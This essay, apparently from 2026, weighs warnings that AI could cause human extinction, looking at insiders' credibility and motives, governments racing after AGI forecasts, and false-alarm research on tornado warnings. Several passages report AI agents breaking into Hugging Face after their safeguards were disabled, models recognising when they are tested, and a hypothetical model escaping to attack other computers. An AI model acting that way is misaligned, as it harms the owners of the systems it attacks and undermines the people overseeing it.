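Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In posts quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

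Taken literally, Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believed. His statement includes a date but no probability, since "could" applies even to something with a 1% chance of happening. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. That decade ends in 2036, about six years after Coxon's date.

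Coxon mentioned closer dates in interviews. According to the International Business Times article *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that his colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time". He also told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction.

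He gave up Anthropic shares to say this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of them would have vested (become his to keep). He said he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns part of OpenAI, so he could profit if his warning made investors keener on AI in general. But he had just accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and suggested a ban that would probably make his stake less valuable.

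Tenbarge attacked him for having worked at Anthropic for only four months, but that is enough time to learn how colleagues talk about their work, which was the main thing he was reporting. Some news reports overstated his time there. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives his time at the lab as three years, which was his combined time at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. If so, they are understating their fears in public, whereas the charge of insincerity implies that they exaggerate them. His account is hearsay, but Hubinger and two other Anthropic safety researchers publicly supported it. Their support is weaker evidence than his resignation, because they still work at Anthropic and Jacobin suspects that the company approved Hubinger's statement. Still, Hubinger also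 said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which would be an odd way to promote the company weeks before it filed to sell shares.

Other people have also given up jobs or risked money to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Amodei, by contrast, owns a large stake in Anthropic. Insincerity may explain some executives' statements, but it does not explain well why so many people without a stake say similar things.

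### Why Coxon's posts spread

Coxon's announcement got more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's 2024 resignation post from OpenAI got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million in 48 hours. Both had more senior jobs than Coxon. The companies' interest in publicity hardly explains the difference, since Anthropic had much the same reason to want attention in February, although by September it was closer to selling shares.

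Lichtenberg has two better explanations. The first is that the public had turned against data centres. Polls began to show majority opposition around February and March, and by September 64% of people in one survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. The second is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence for or against Coxon's claim. Coxon's blunt warning of death by 2030 may also have helped, since it is more frightening than Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

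### Whether insiders are reliable

The science writer Philip Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. Yet his article *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) appeared under the claim that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he cited the recent attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Ball points out that Coxon needed no inside knowledge to cite it, and complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at 10%.

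Ball also thinks the industry's language shifts responsibility from companies to their products. News reports said OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. An insider might prefer a story about a dangerously clever machine to one about careless colleagues.

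Coxon did have some inside knowledge. He told Axios that models recognising when researchers are testing them was now "just a daily fact" of the work. People who train models can see unreleased results and are well placed to say how fast AI is improving. But estimating the chance of human extinction also requires knowledge of biology, war and politics, which they may not have. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agrees with Marcus that most insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect catastrophe to come. Ball's objections are therefore better reasons to doubt Hubinger's 10% than to doubt an insider's account of recent progress.

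Insiders can also form mistaken beliefs together. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men building machines beyond ordinary understanding, and were so successful that they now seem to believe it themselves. Jacobin adds that belief in the danger can justify building AI, because conscientious people want to build it before reckless ones do. Coxon described Anthropic's staff in almost the same way, as people who understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly. This belief may be honest, but it is also convenient for people whose shares gain value if they keep building AI.

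Anthropic's hiring may reinforce such beliefs. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company asks candidates about putting its mission ahead of its future share price. The question may screen out people who only want to get rich, but it probably also favours people who already think that AI is extremely powerful and dangerous. If 50 employees agree that AGI is near, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who reached that conclusion separately. Staff at safety nonprofits often have the same friends and read the same forums, so they can have this bias without owning any shares.

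An employee with shares in an AI company has a financial reason to exaggerate how soon AI will be able to do most office work, but also to play down the chance that it will kill people. So the charge of bias is more convincing against a short timeline than against a high estimate of the danger.

### Whether alarm helps the companies

Serazio thinks alarm sells AI because a technology that can end civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* gives an example from April 2026, when Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release and gave access only to a few vetted companies. The column compares this with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, and cites research going back to the 1940s which found that people can be more persuasive if they admit the weaknesses in their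 case.

An announcement that Mythos can find serious flaws in other companies' software advertises something customers might want. A warning that some future system may kill everyone is a much worse advertisement for today's models, but it could still attract investors, who are buying a share of future profits.

Anthropic had a chance to use this pitch in October, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But the quantum-computing company Quantinuum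 wrote 50,400 words about its risks, and hardly anyone accuses it of using catastrophe as a sales pitch. Companies have to disclose risks to investors, and a long list also helps protect them from lawsuits.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot". He also found that its core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if the plan failed. The founders' letter did present avoiding AI's dangers as part of the company's purpose. Anthropic's pitch to investors therefore promoted rapid progress and the company's sense of responsibility, but not the prospect of everyone's death. This supports the charge of sales talk more for claims about short timelines than for claims about doom.

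Alarm can also cost a company money. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's posts, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any leading AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business.

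Alarm can raise or lower a company's value, depending on the size of these effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alarm adds 5% to a company's value by attracting customers and investors, and that a pause would cut its value by 40%. If the alarm makes a pause 10 percentage points more likely, the expected cost is 4%, and the company gains 1% overall. At 20 points, the expected cost is 8%, and the company loses 3% overall. Investigations would add to the cost even if they found nothing.

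A pause that also binds rivals hurts a company less than one it takes alone. Mowshowitz says Anthropic won't slow down by itself and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Jones suspects that companies call for regulation because it raises their rivals' costs. That could be true of some rules, but Coxon's suggested ban on improving models would hurt Anthropic too, since its business plan depends on improving them.

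### What a motive can show

AGI may be near even if a speaker has a strong motive to say so. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within three years. Suppose also that an expert with nothing to gain would predict this 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The expert's prediction should raise the listener's estimate to about 69%. If a company head would make the same prediction 90% of the time if it were true but 60% of the time if it were false, hearing it should raise the estimate only to about 27%. If the company head would make the prediction whether or not it were true, the estimate should stay at 20%.

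It shouldn't fall below 20%, because a worthless prediction is not evidence of the opposite. Jones goes too far by treating the industry's record of hype as a reason to doubt that AI is speeding up its own development, and by saying there is no evidence that it is. METR's report, published a month later, gave outsiders at least some numbers to examine that don't depend on Coxon's or Hubinger's motives. Marcus was more careful. According to Talking Points Memo, he thought Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, but found Coxon's account of the two labs disconcerting and plausible.

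## Whether governments told of imminent AGI respond by racing

People who publish short AGI timelines mostly hope that governments will respond with inspections or a pause, but officials who believe them may instead decide that their country must build AGI first and launch a crash programme. A government could intensify the race more than private investors can, because besides providing money it can take over laboratories, commandeer electricity and classify the research.

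*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the historical case for this worry. It describes two occasions when well-meaning American experts thought they were racing a totalitarian enemy that was barely competing. The essay relies mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans. Other historians support much of the story but think the experts' warnings had less influence.

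### The atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939, afraid that Germany would build a bomb, he helped write a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. They asked for regular contact between the government and physicists, a supply of uranium and faster experiments. Roosevelt set up a committee, which began by giving the physicists $6,000. He approved a serious programme only in October 1941, 26 months after the letter's date. The resulting Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

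Britain's MAUD committee of scientists probably did more to change his mind. In July 1941 it reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, thought that without this report the war might well have ended before anyone dropped an atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein has argued that the Americans would probably have built the bomb even if Einstein had never signed anything. If so, the credit goes to the MAUD scientists instead. Their report was also a forecast with a date, about a year and a half too early, and it helped to start a crash programme.

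Germany decided against a comparable effort in 1942. The essay attributes this to Hitler, but the historian Mark Walker traces it to army weapons officials, who concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists advising him expected a bomb to take three or four years, and Germany was short of materials and workers. Timelines also influenced the American government, which built a bomb partly because scientists said it might be ready in time.

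That is good evidence that a short timeline can start a government programme, but weaker evidence that the scientists were wrong to speak. German chemists had discovered fission, and nobody in Washington could have known in 1941 what Berlin would decide the next year. The essay suggests that fear of Hitler brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because a peacetime government would have struggled to justify the cost. This is plausible but speculative, since the Soviet Union might have built a bomb first.

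Keeping quiet didn't reliably prevent a race either. As David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a programme.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviets would soon be far ahead in long-range missiles. By the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred of these missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. At RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, didn't join RAND's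 generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

Ellsberg and his colleagues had overestimated the Soviet missile force. He remembers a secret 1961 estimate of exactly four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones. The declassified estimate of September 1961 is higher, at 10 to 25 launchers, but either figure is a small fraction of what they had feared.

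The essay suggests that the feared gap brought American missiles forward by about five years, but the dates don't fit this very well. Eisenhower had made a long-range missile a top national priority in 1955, two years before the Gaither Report. He did so partly because he feared a Soviet missile. The Soviets were in fact developing one, and they tested theirs successfully first, though the Americans misjudged how many the Soviets would deploy.

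Fear of a missile gap helped increase the number of American missiles. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed and rejected much of the Gaither Report's advice, including an expensive programme of fallout shelters. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The strategist Desmond Ball found in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that Kennedy's administration kept expanding the missile force even after learning that the forecast was wrong and the United States was ahead. It settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because officials thought Congress wouldn't accept fewer.

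The essay selected these cases because the experts had overestimated their rival, but it acknowledges that intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. American officials once expected the Soviets to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they took four years. The essay's most worrying example for anyone who wants a pause on AI is from the 1970s, when the Soviet leadership assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons and ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. President Nixon had already abandoned the American programme. A country's announcement that it has stopped may do little good unless its rivals can verify that it has.

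### Where the comparison with AGI fails

Both famous warnings called for the government to build something, so officials who funded bombs and missiles were following the advice they were given. Most of the people now warning about AGI want governments to slow it down, so an official who responded with a crash programme would be rejecting their recommendation. The historical cases can't show how often officials respond that way.

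The benefit of having the technology first was also clearer for the atomic bomb in 1941 than it is for AGI. A bomb does nothing until someone uses it, whereas forecasters like Paul Christiano fear that AGI would escape the control of whoever built it. A government that believed both the short timeline and the danger would have little reason to want AGI first, but one that believed only the timeline would have a strong reason, much like the investor who believes that AGI is near and ignores the danger.

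Another difference is that several companies are already racing to build AGI with private money, whereas there was no uranium-bomb industry in 1939. A national project might speed them up with public funds, or slow them down by closing some laboratories and tightening security at the rest. Officials can also learn a good deal about a rival country's progress by testing the models its companies release, which Ellsberg could not do with Soviet missiles. They still can't see unreleased models or know what a foreign government intends.

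The essay nevertheless warns of an "AGI gap", in which safety-minded experts decide that an adversary has perhaps a one-in-ten chance of building AGI first and call for a national sprint. At 0.4% of GDP, such a project would have cost about $84 billion a year when the essay appeared. The essay advises finding out whether there is a race before joining it, and being wary when secrecy makes that hard to establish.

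### From *Situational Awareness* to a proposed Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, is the clearest case of a short timeline paired with a call for a national effort. Aschenbrenner thought AGI might arrive by 2027 and expected an intelligence explosion to produce superintelligence soon after. He predicted that the American government would recognise this and have some form of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028, because he believed no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence. The project might be a partnership with the labs and their cloud providers, similar to the Pentagon's work with defence contractors, rather than outright nationalisation.

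He both predicted this and thought it was the right course. He wanted the labs to protect their secrets from Chinese spies immediately, and he wanted the biggest computing clusters to be in the United States or allied democracies. He thought a comfortable American lead would give researchers some spare months to work on safety at the most dangerous point. He wanted Washington to secure that lead before offering China and others a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. His argument for racing was therefore partly about safety, which makes it more persuasive to people who take the danger seriously than a simple appeal to beat China. It depends on the lead being real and on somebody choosing to use it for safety work.

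In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal its top recommendation. It asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI projects its highest priority for scarce supplies. The Commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive domains and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

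The Commission's recommendation can't be confidently credited to Aschenbrenner, because it names no forecaster and gives no date for AGI. His essay was, however, widely read in Washington, and Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media that September. The wording of the Commission's recommendation shows that talk of AGI had reached its members, but their job is to look for threats from China, and they would probably have recommended some kind of AI programme anyway. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected at the time that the report hardly supported the idea that China was racing to AGI. If he was right, the Commission was close to repeating the mistake of the missile gap. Congress did not create the programme over the following year.

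### Why a rival might not stand by

The best-known objection to such a project came in March 2025 from people who also think superintelligence may be near and decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that China would not tolerate an American Manhattan Project. If the project succeeded, the United States could dominate China, and if it then lost control of the superintelligence, everyone could die. Either prospect would give China a reason to stop the project before it finished.

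China could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and escalate to open cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres, which are hard to hide because they are large, hot and use a great deal of electricity. Hendrycks and his co-authors called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine that neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive. They thought it already roughly described the situation, and wanted governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection.

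In this standoff, a convincing forecast of imminent AGI could discourage a crash programme, because its backers would expect sabotage. If the programme went ahead anyway, the same forecast could bring on the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's superintelligence would do a country 100 units of harm, that sabotage works half the time, and that retaliation would do 20 units of harm. If the country thinks the rival's project has a 30% chance of success, sabotage prevents an expected 15 units of harm, less than the retaliation would cause. If a forecast raises that estimate to 50%, sabotage prevents an expected 25 units and becomes worthwhile.

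Sabotage may also be too difficult or too slow for this to work. AI research improves in many small steps, at several companies, and a government may not recognise the decisive one until after it has happened. The government would also have to risk a war over a forecast, when its own advisers may disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. But a publicly announced programme to race to AGI, as the Commission proposed, would remove some of that doubt.

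### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order told the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on them and use those models to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. Officials said the aim was to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The order doesn't set AGI as a goal, so it differs from the crash programme that Aschenbrenner had predicted.

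The Genesis Mission order describes a race for technological dominance in AI, and the mission's tools might eventually help AI researchers too. But a programme to find better battery materials makes sense even if AGI is fifty years away. The mission is evidence that the American government wants to lead in AI, but it provides little evidence of how officials respond when someone tells them that AGI is imminent.

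### Hinton in Dublin

A year later, on 13 November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton gave European leaders such a warning in person. Two days earlier he had said he would pass on the 18-month forecast he took from Christiano's lectures, and Freedom Bunker quotes him as adding, "We'll see how they react." La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that in December 2024 his own estimate was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years.

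The EU called the meeting, its leaders' first on AI, largely to discuss catching up with the United States and China. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the agenda as "competitiveness first". The other outside speaker was Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral. According to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026), a preparatory note covered Europe's dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and advanced models, and the question of how public-sector demand could help European suppliers.

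Most of the concrete plans concerned investment. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expected about €30 billion for seven large AI computing centres, called "gigafactories". She estimated that Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider technological independence. President Macron announced a meeting of European technology leaders in Paris for 2 December. Leaders agreed mainly to keep talking about risk. They had heard that the danger might be 18 months away, and The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that they will return to AI on 5 February 2027, nearly three months after that warning.

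The timing is evidence against reading this as a government racing in response to a warning. The plan for the gigafactories was well over a year old and had stalled in a dispute over the EU's next long-term budget. The leaders would almost certainly have discussed investment even without Hinton's briefing. At most, the episode shows that his briefing did not change their priorities in one day.

Hinton's warning did change what some leaders said afterwards. In LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*, the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, calls Hinton's plea for global governance and regulation the "key message". Von der Leyen recalled his warning about "runaway AI" and his call for Europe to start a worldwide effort to govern it. She compared AI to medicines, which companies must test intensively before selling. Neither mentioned 18 months in the remarks LBC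 reported. Hinton may have left the date out, or they may have remembered his request and dropped the date.

A better European example of a timeline contributing to a race comes from 2025. That May, von der Leyen told a budget conference that AI, once expected to approach human reasoning around 2050, might do so in 2026. The Commission had already written in its AI Continent plan, which promoted the gigafactories, that the next generation of models should bring a leap towards AGI. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) criticize officials for taking such claims from American technology executives without evidence. More than 200 scientists and scholars signed a letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw her claim.

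Shrishak and Birhane are right that the plan used the prospect of AGI to support spending. But Europe might have spent nearly as much without it, because officials also wanted to reduce the continent's reliance on American companies. In September 2026, von der Leyen also wanted developers to pace their most advanced systems, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). These positions are consistent if she wants Europe to have its own AI and everyone to build the most dangerous kind more slowly, but she can fund only the first.

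### Washington and Beijing

The American response in 2026 was similarly mixed. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to hold talks on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. CBS News reported that Trump said the next day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

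Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave more detail about the talks on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Bessent also said they wanted to keep human judgement in control of the technology and avoid a misunderstanding between their systems. Trump and Xi planned to take the talks further in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent still expected the countries to compete for supremacy in AI.

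None of this requires either country to slow down. The nearest Cold War equivalent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how easily they could misread each other. The hotline made an accidental war less likely, though the arms race continued. An incident channel for AI could also lower the risk of accidental war, especially if a model escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, which Beijing might otherwise mistake for a deliberate attack.

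The talks are evidence against the strongest version of the worry, which is that governments can only race once they take superintelligence seriously. But they don't show that warnings led to cooperation. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before the September agreement, and that attack may have done more than any forecast to persuade officials that they needed a way to call each other.

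### What governments would have done anyway

Much of the race between states predates the publicity about short timelines. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost two years before *Situational Awareness*. Officials already wanted AI for economic growth, surveillance and weapons. Blaming forecasters for a particular programme would require evidence that officials acted sooner, or spent more, because they expected AGI.

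| Government action | Mentions AGI or superintelligence | Sign that forecasts influenced it | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's call for an AGI programme, 2024 | Yes | Wording similar to Aschenbrenner's, but no documented link | Existing rivalry with China |
| EU's AI Continent plan, 2025 | Yes | The plan refers to an expected leap towards AGI | Dependence on American suppliers |
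| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Not as a goal | None | Scientific and economic competition |
| US-China talks, 2026 | Yes | Officials adopted the term "superintelligence" | Incidents involving AI agents |

The first of these was only a recommendation, so the EU's plan is the best example of an actual government programme that officials justified partly by saying AGI was near. Even there, the claim may have been an extra argument for a plan they had already decided on. Minutes or internal memos comparing options under different timelines would be much better evidence, but historians waited decades for the equivalent documents on the missile gap.

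A forecast could still strongly influence a programme it didn't start. German officials already had a uranium project in 1942, but they decided not to expand it because they believed a bomb was years away. If an American president were considering a national AGI project in 2027, a confident forecast that it would succeed within a year might persuade him to approve it.

### Whether a specific request helps

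A warning without a request leaves officials to work out the response themselves, and they will probably choose something they already want. Forecasters can ask for a particular measure to prevent this, but past cases suggest that it helps only somewhat and that officials pick the parts they like. Eisenhower accepted some of the Gaither Report's advice on missiles but refused to build the shelters it recommended. Aschenbrenner asked for a fast American project and for restraint once it had a lead, and a government could easily adopt only the first part.

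Szilárd found that it was much harder to stop a programme than to start one. In July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, he organised a petition asking Truman to decide personally whether to use the bomb, and to use it only if Japan had refused to surrender on stated terms. Seventy scientists signed it. The army held it back, and Truman probably never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. The government had needed the physicists' help in 1941, but by 1945 it had the bomb and could ignore them. Researchers who would support a national AGI project only if it stops when it becomes dangerous should therefore settle, before they join, who can stop it.

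Hinton's request for global governance was easy to endorse because it didn't require anyone to give anything up or meet a deadline. If he had asked every country to inspect its largest data centres by the end of 2027, leaders would have found it harder to agree, but he could have checked whether they did it. They would also have been less likely to mistake the request for a reason to build faster.

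The arms controllers of the early 1960s had more success with detailed proposals. While the claim of a missile gap was being discredited, a group around a joint Harvard and MIT seminar worked out how rivals who distrusted each other could still limit their weapons. Several members then joined the government and, according to *Are you really in a race?*, later contributed to the arms-control agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The agreement took more than ten years, during which both countries built far more missiles. Anyone who expects AGI by 2028 would need governments to move much faster, and so has a strong reason to bring them a finished proposal along with the forecast.

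## What research on storm warnings shows about false alarms

No one knows how much a missed AGI date would damage a forecaster's credibility, but psychologists and meteorologists have studied the cry-wolf effect in storm warnings for decades. Tornado warnings are well suited to studying it because about three in four American ones are false alarms.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the effect in the laboratory, in work published as a book in 1984. He threatened volunteers with painful electric shocks and then called them off. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy. But people can trust a warning less and still act on it. A family that only half believes a siren may still go down to the basement, because doing so takes little effort.

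### Tornado deaths

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested whether tornadoes did more harm in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. Their 2009 paper, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, adjusting for other influences such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance notice. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The effect persisted when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

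The tornado death data are the best evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, since they don't depend on anyone's memory or intentions. But Simmons and Sutter didn't observe anyone ignoring a warning. Tornadoes may be harder to forecast in some places, and the same conditions could cause both false alarms and deaths there.

They also found that false alarms and advance notice had effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes. Someone who publishes a short AGI timeline to give governments more time faces a similar trade-off, although the gains and losses may not be equal.

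### What people in warned counties did

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month, and asked what they had done. They compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over about three years.

People were less likely to take protective action in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. In the published estimates, a ten-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

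Yet people had little idea how often the warnings were false. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, about 65% chose 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of these areas. After adjusting for other factors, Trainor and colleagues found that people's ratings weren't related to the actual share of false warnings or to how people responded to warnings.

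The researchers urged readers to interpret the link with behaviour cautiously, and there are good reasons to. Only 11% of the households in their sample responded. The 804 people lived in just 17 areas, so the study in effect compares 17 false alarm ratios. Some of those areas had just had a violent tornado and others had had none, but the statistical model didn't adjust for that.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, got a different result with a larger sample. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states, the region where most American tornado deaths occur. They matched each person's county to five years of warning records. On average, about 87% of the warnings had been false, but respondents estimated 39%. Their estimates did not correlate with the actual rates in their counties.

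Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they had acted on a past warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with the odds rising about 0.8% for each extra percentage point in the perceived ratio.

That finding is odd, and it probably doesn't mean that false alarms encourage people to take shelter. People who rated tornado alerts as accurate were also more likely to have acted. Yet the accuracy and false alarm ratings were almost unrelated, though people who think most alerts are accurate should also think few are false. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely both notice false alarms and take shelter. People who have taken shelter unnecessarily are also likely to remember the false alarm.

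Lim and colleagues also asked how a false alarm would affect people's response to later warnings. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. Many people apparently agreed with both. The most common feelings after a false alarm included relief and gratitude, and anger did not measurably increase. Lim and colleagues advised forecasters to issue a tornado warning when they are unsure, which is hard to reconcile with the even trade-off that Simmons and Sutter found.

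### Hurricanes, a dam and a missile

Evacuating from a hurricane is much more of a burden than going down to the basement, since people have to pay for travel and lodging and leave their homes unguarded, so false alarms might do more damage. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter tested this in *Crying Wolf* (1998), a study of how people on the Carolina coast responded to evacuation orders for hurricanes Bertha and Fran in 1996. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina, so South Carolinians who evacuated had left for storms that missed them.

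Dow and Cutter found little sign of a cry-wolf effect. According to LeClerc's (2014) summary of their work in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, residents relied more on their own tolerance of risk and felt that official warnings didn't take their circumstances into account. He also cites a 1991 analysis in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily were ready to evacuate again. A later field study, however, found that earlier false alarms were a factor in some residents' decisions to stay.

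Carnation, a small town in Washington State, lies downstream of a dam whose failure could send a 30-foot wave through the valley. In July 2020, workers accidentally set off the siren, and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. Residents jammed the roads, and one went home and waited to die. There were seven more false alarms by March 2024. The mayor, who drove to the evacuation site each time, told Nautilus that "nobody's coming up". The resident who had waited to die said she would now try to find out whether an alarm was real before leaving.

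In January 2018, a mistaken alert warned people in Hawaii of an incoming ballistic missile, and the correction came 38 minutes later. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would prepare better for the next alert. The false alarm apparently made some people complacent and others more careful, and averaging their responses could hide both effects.

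### The road-salting experiment

An experiment can control how many false alarms people experience, which a survey can't. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had psychology students play the manager of a company that salts a town's roads. They recruited 388 students and analysed the decisions of 354, excluding those who seemed not to take the task seriously or who salted every night. LeClerc's dissertation reports the results more fully.

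Each student decided whether to salt on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting made sense whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. Students could win real money if they had enough left in their budget at the end.

Most students saw a temperature forecast along with advice from a computer on whether to salt. The researchers varied how high the chance of a freeze had to be before the computer advised salting. Lowering this threshold produced more false alarms but missed fewer freezes. The students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6. The researchers measured compliance by comparing students' choices with those of students who had no advice, so a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

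| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
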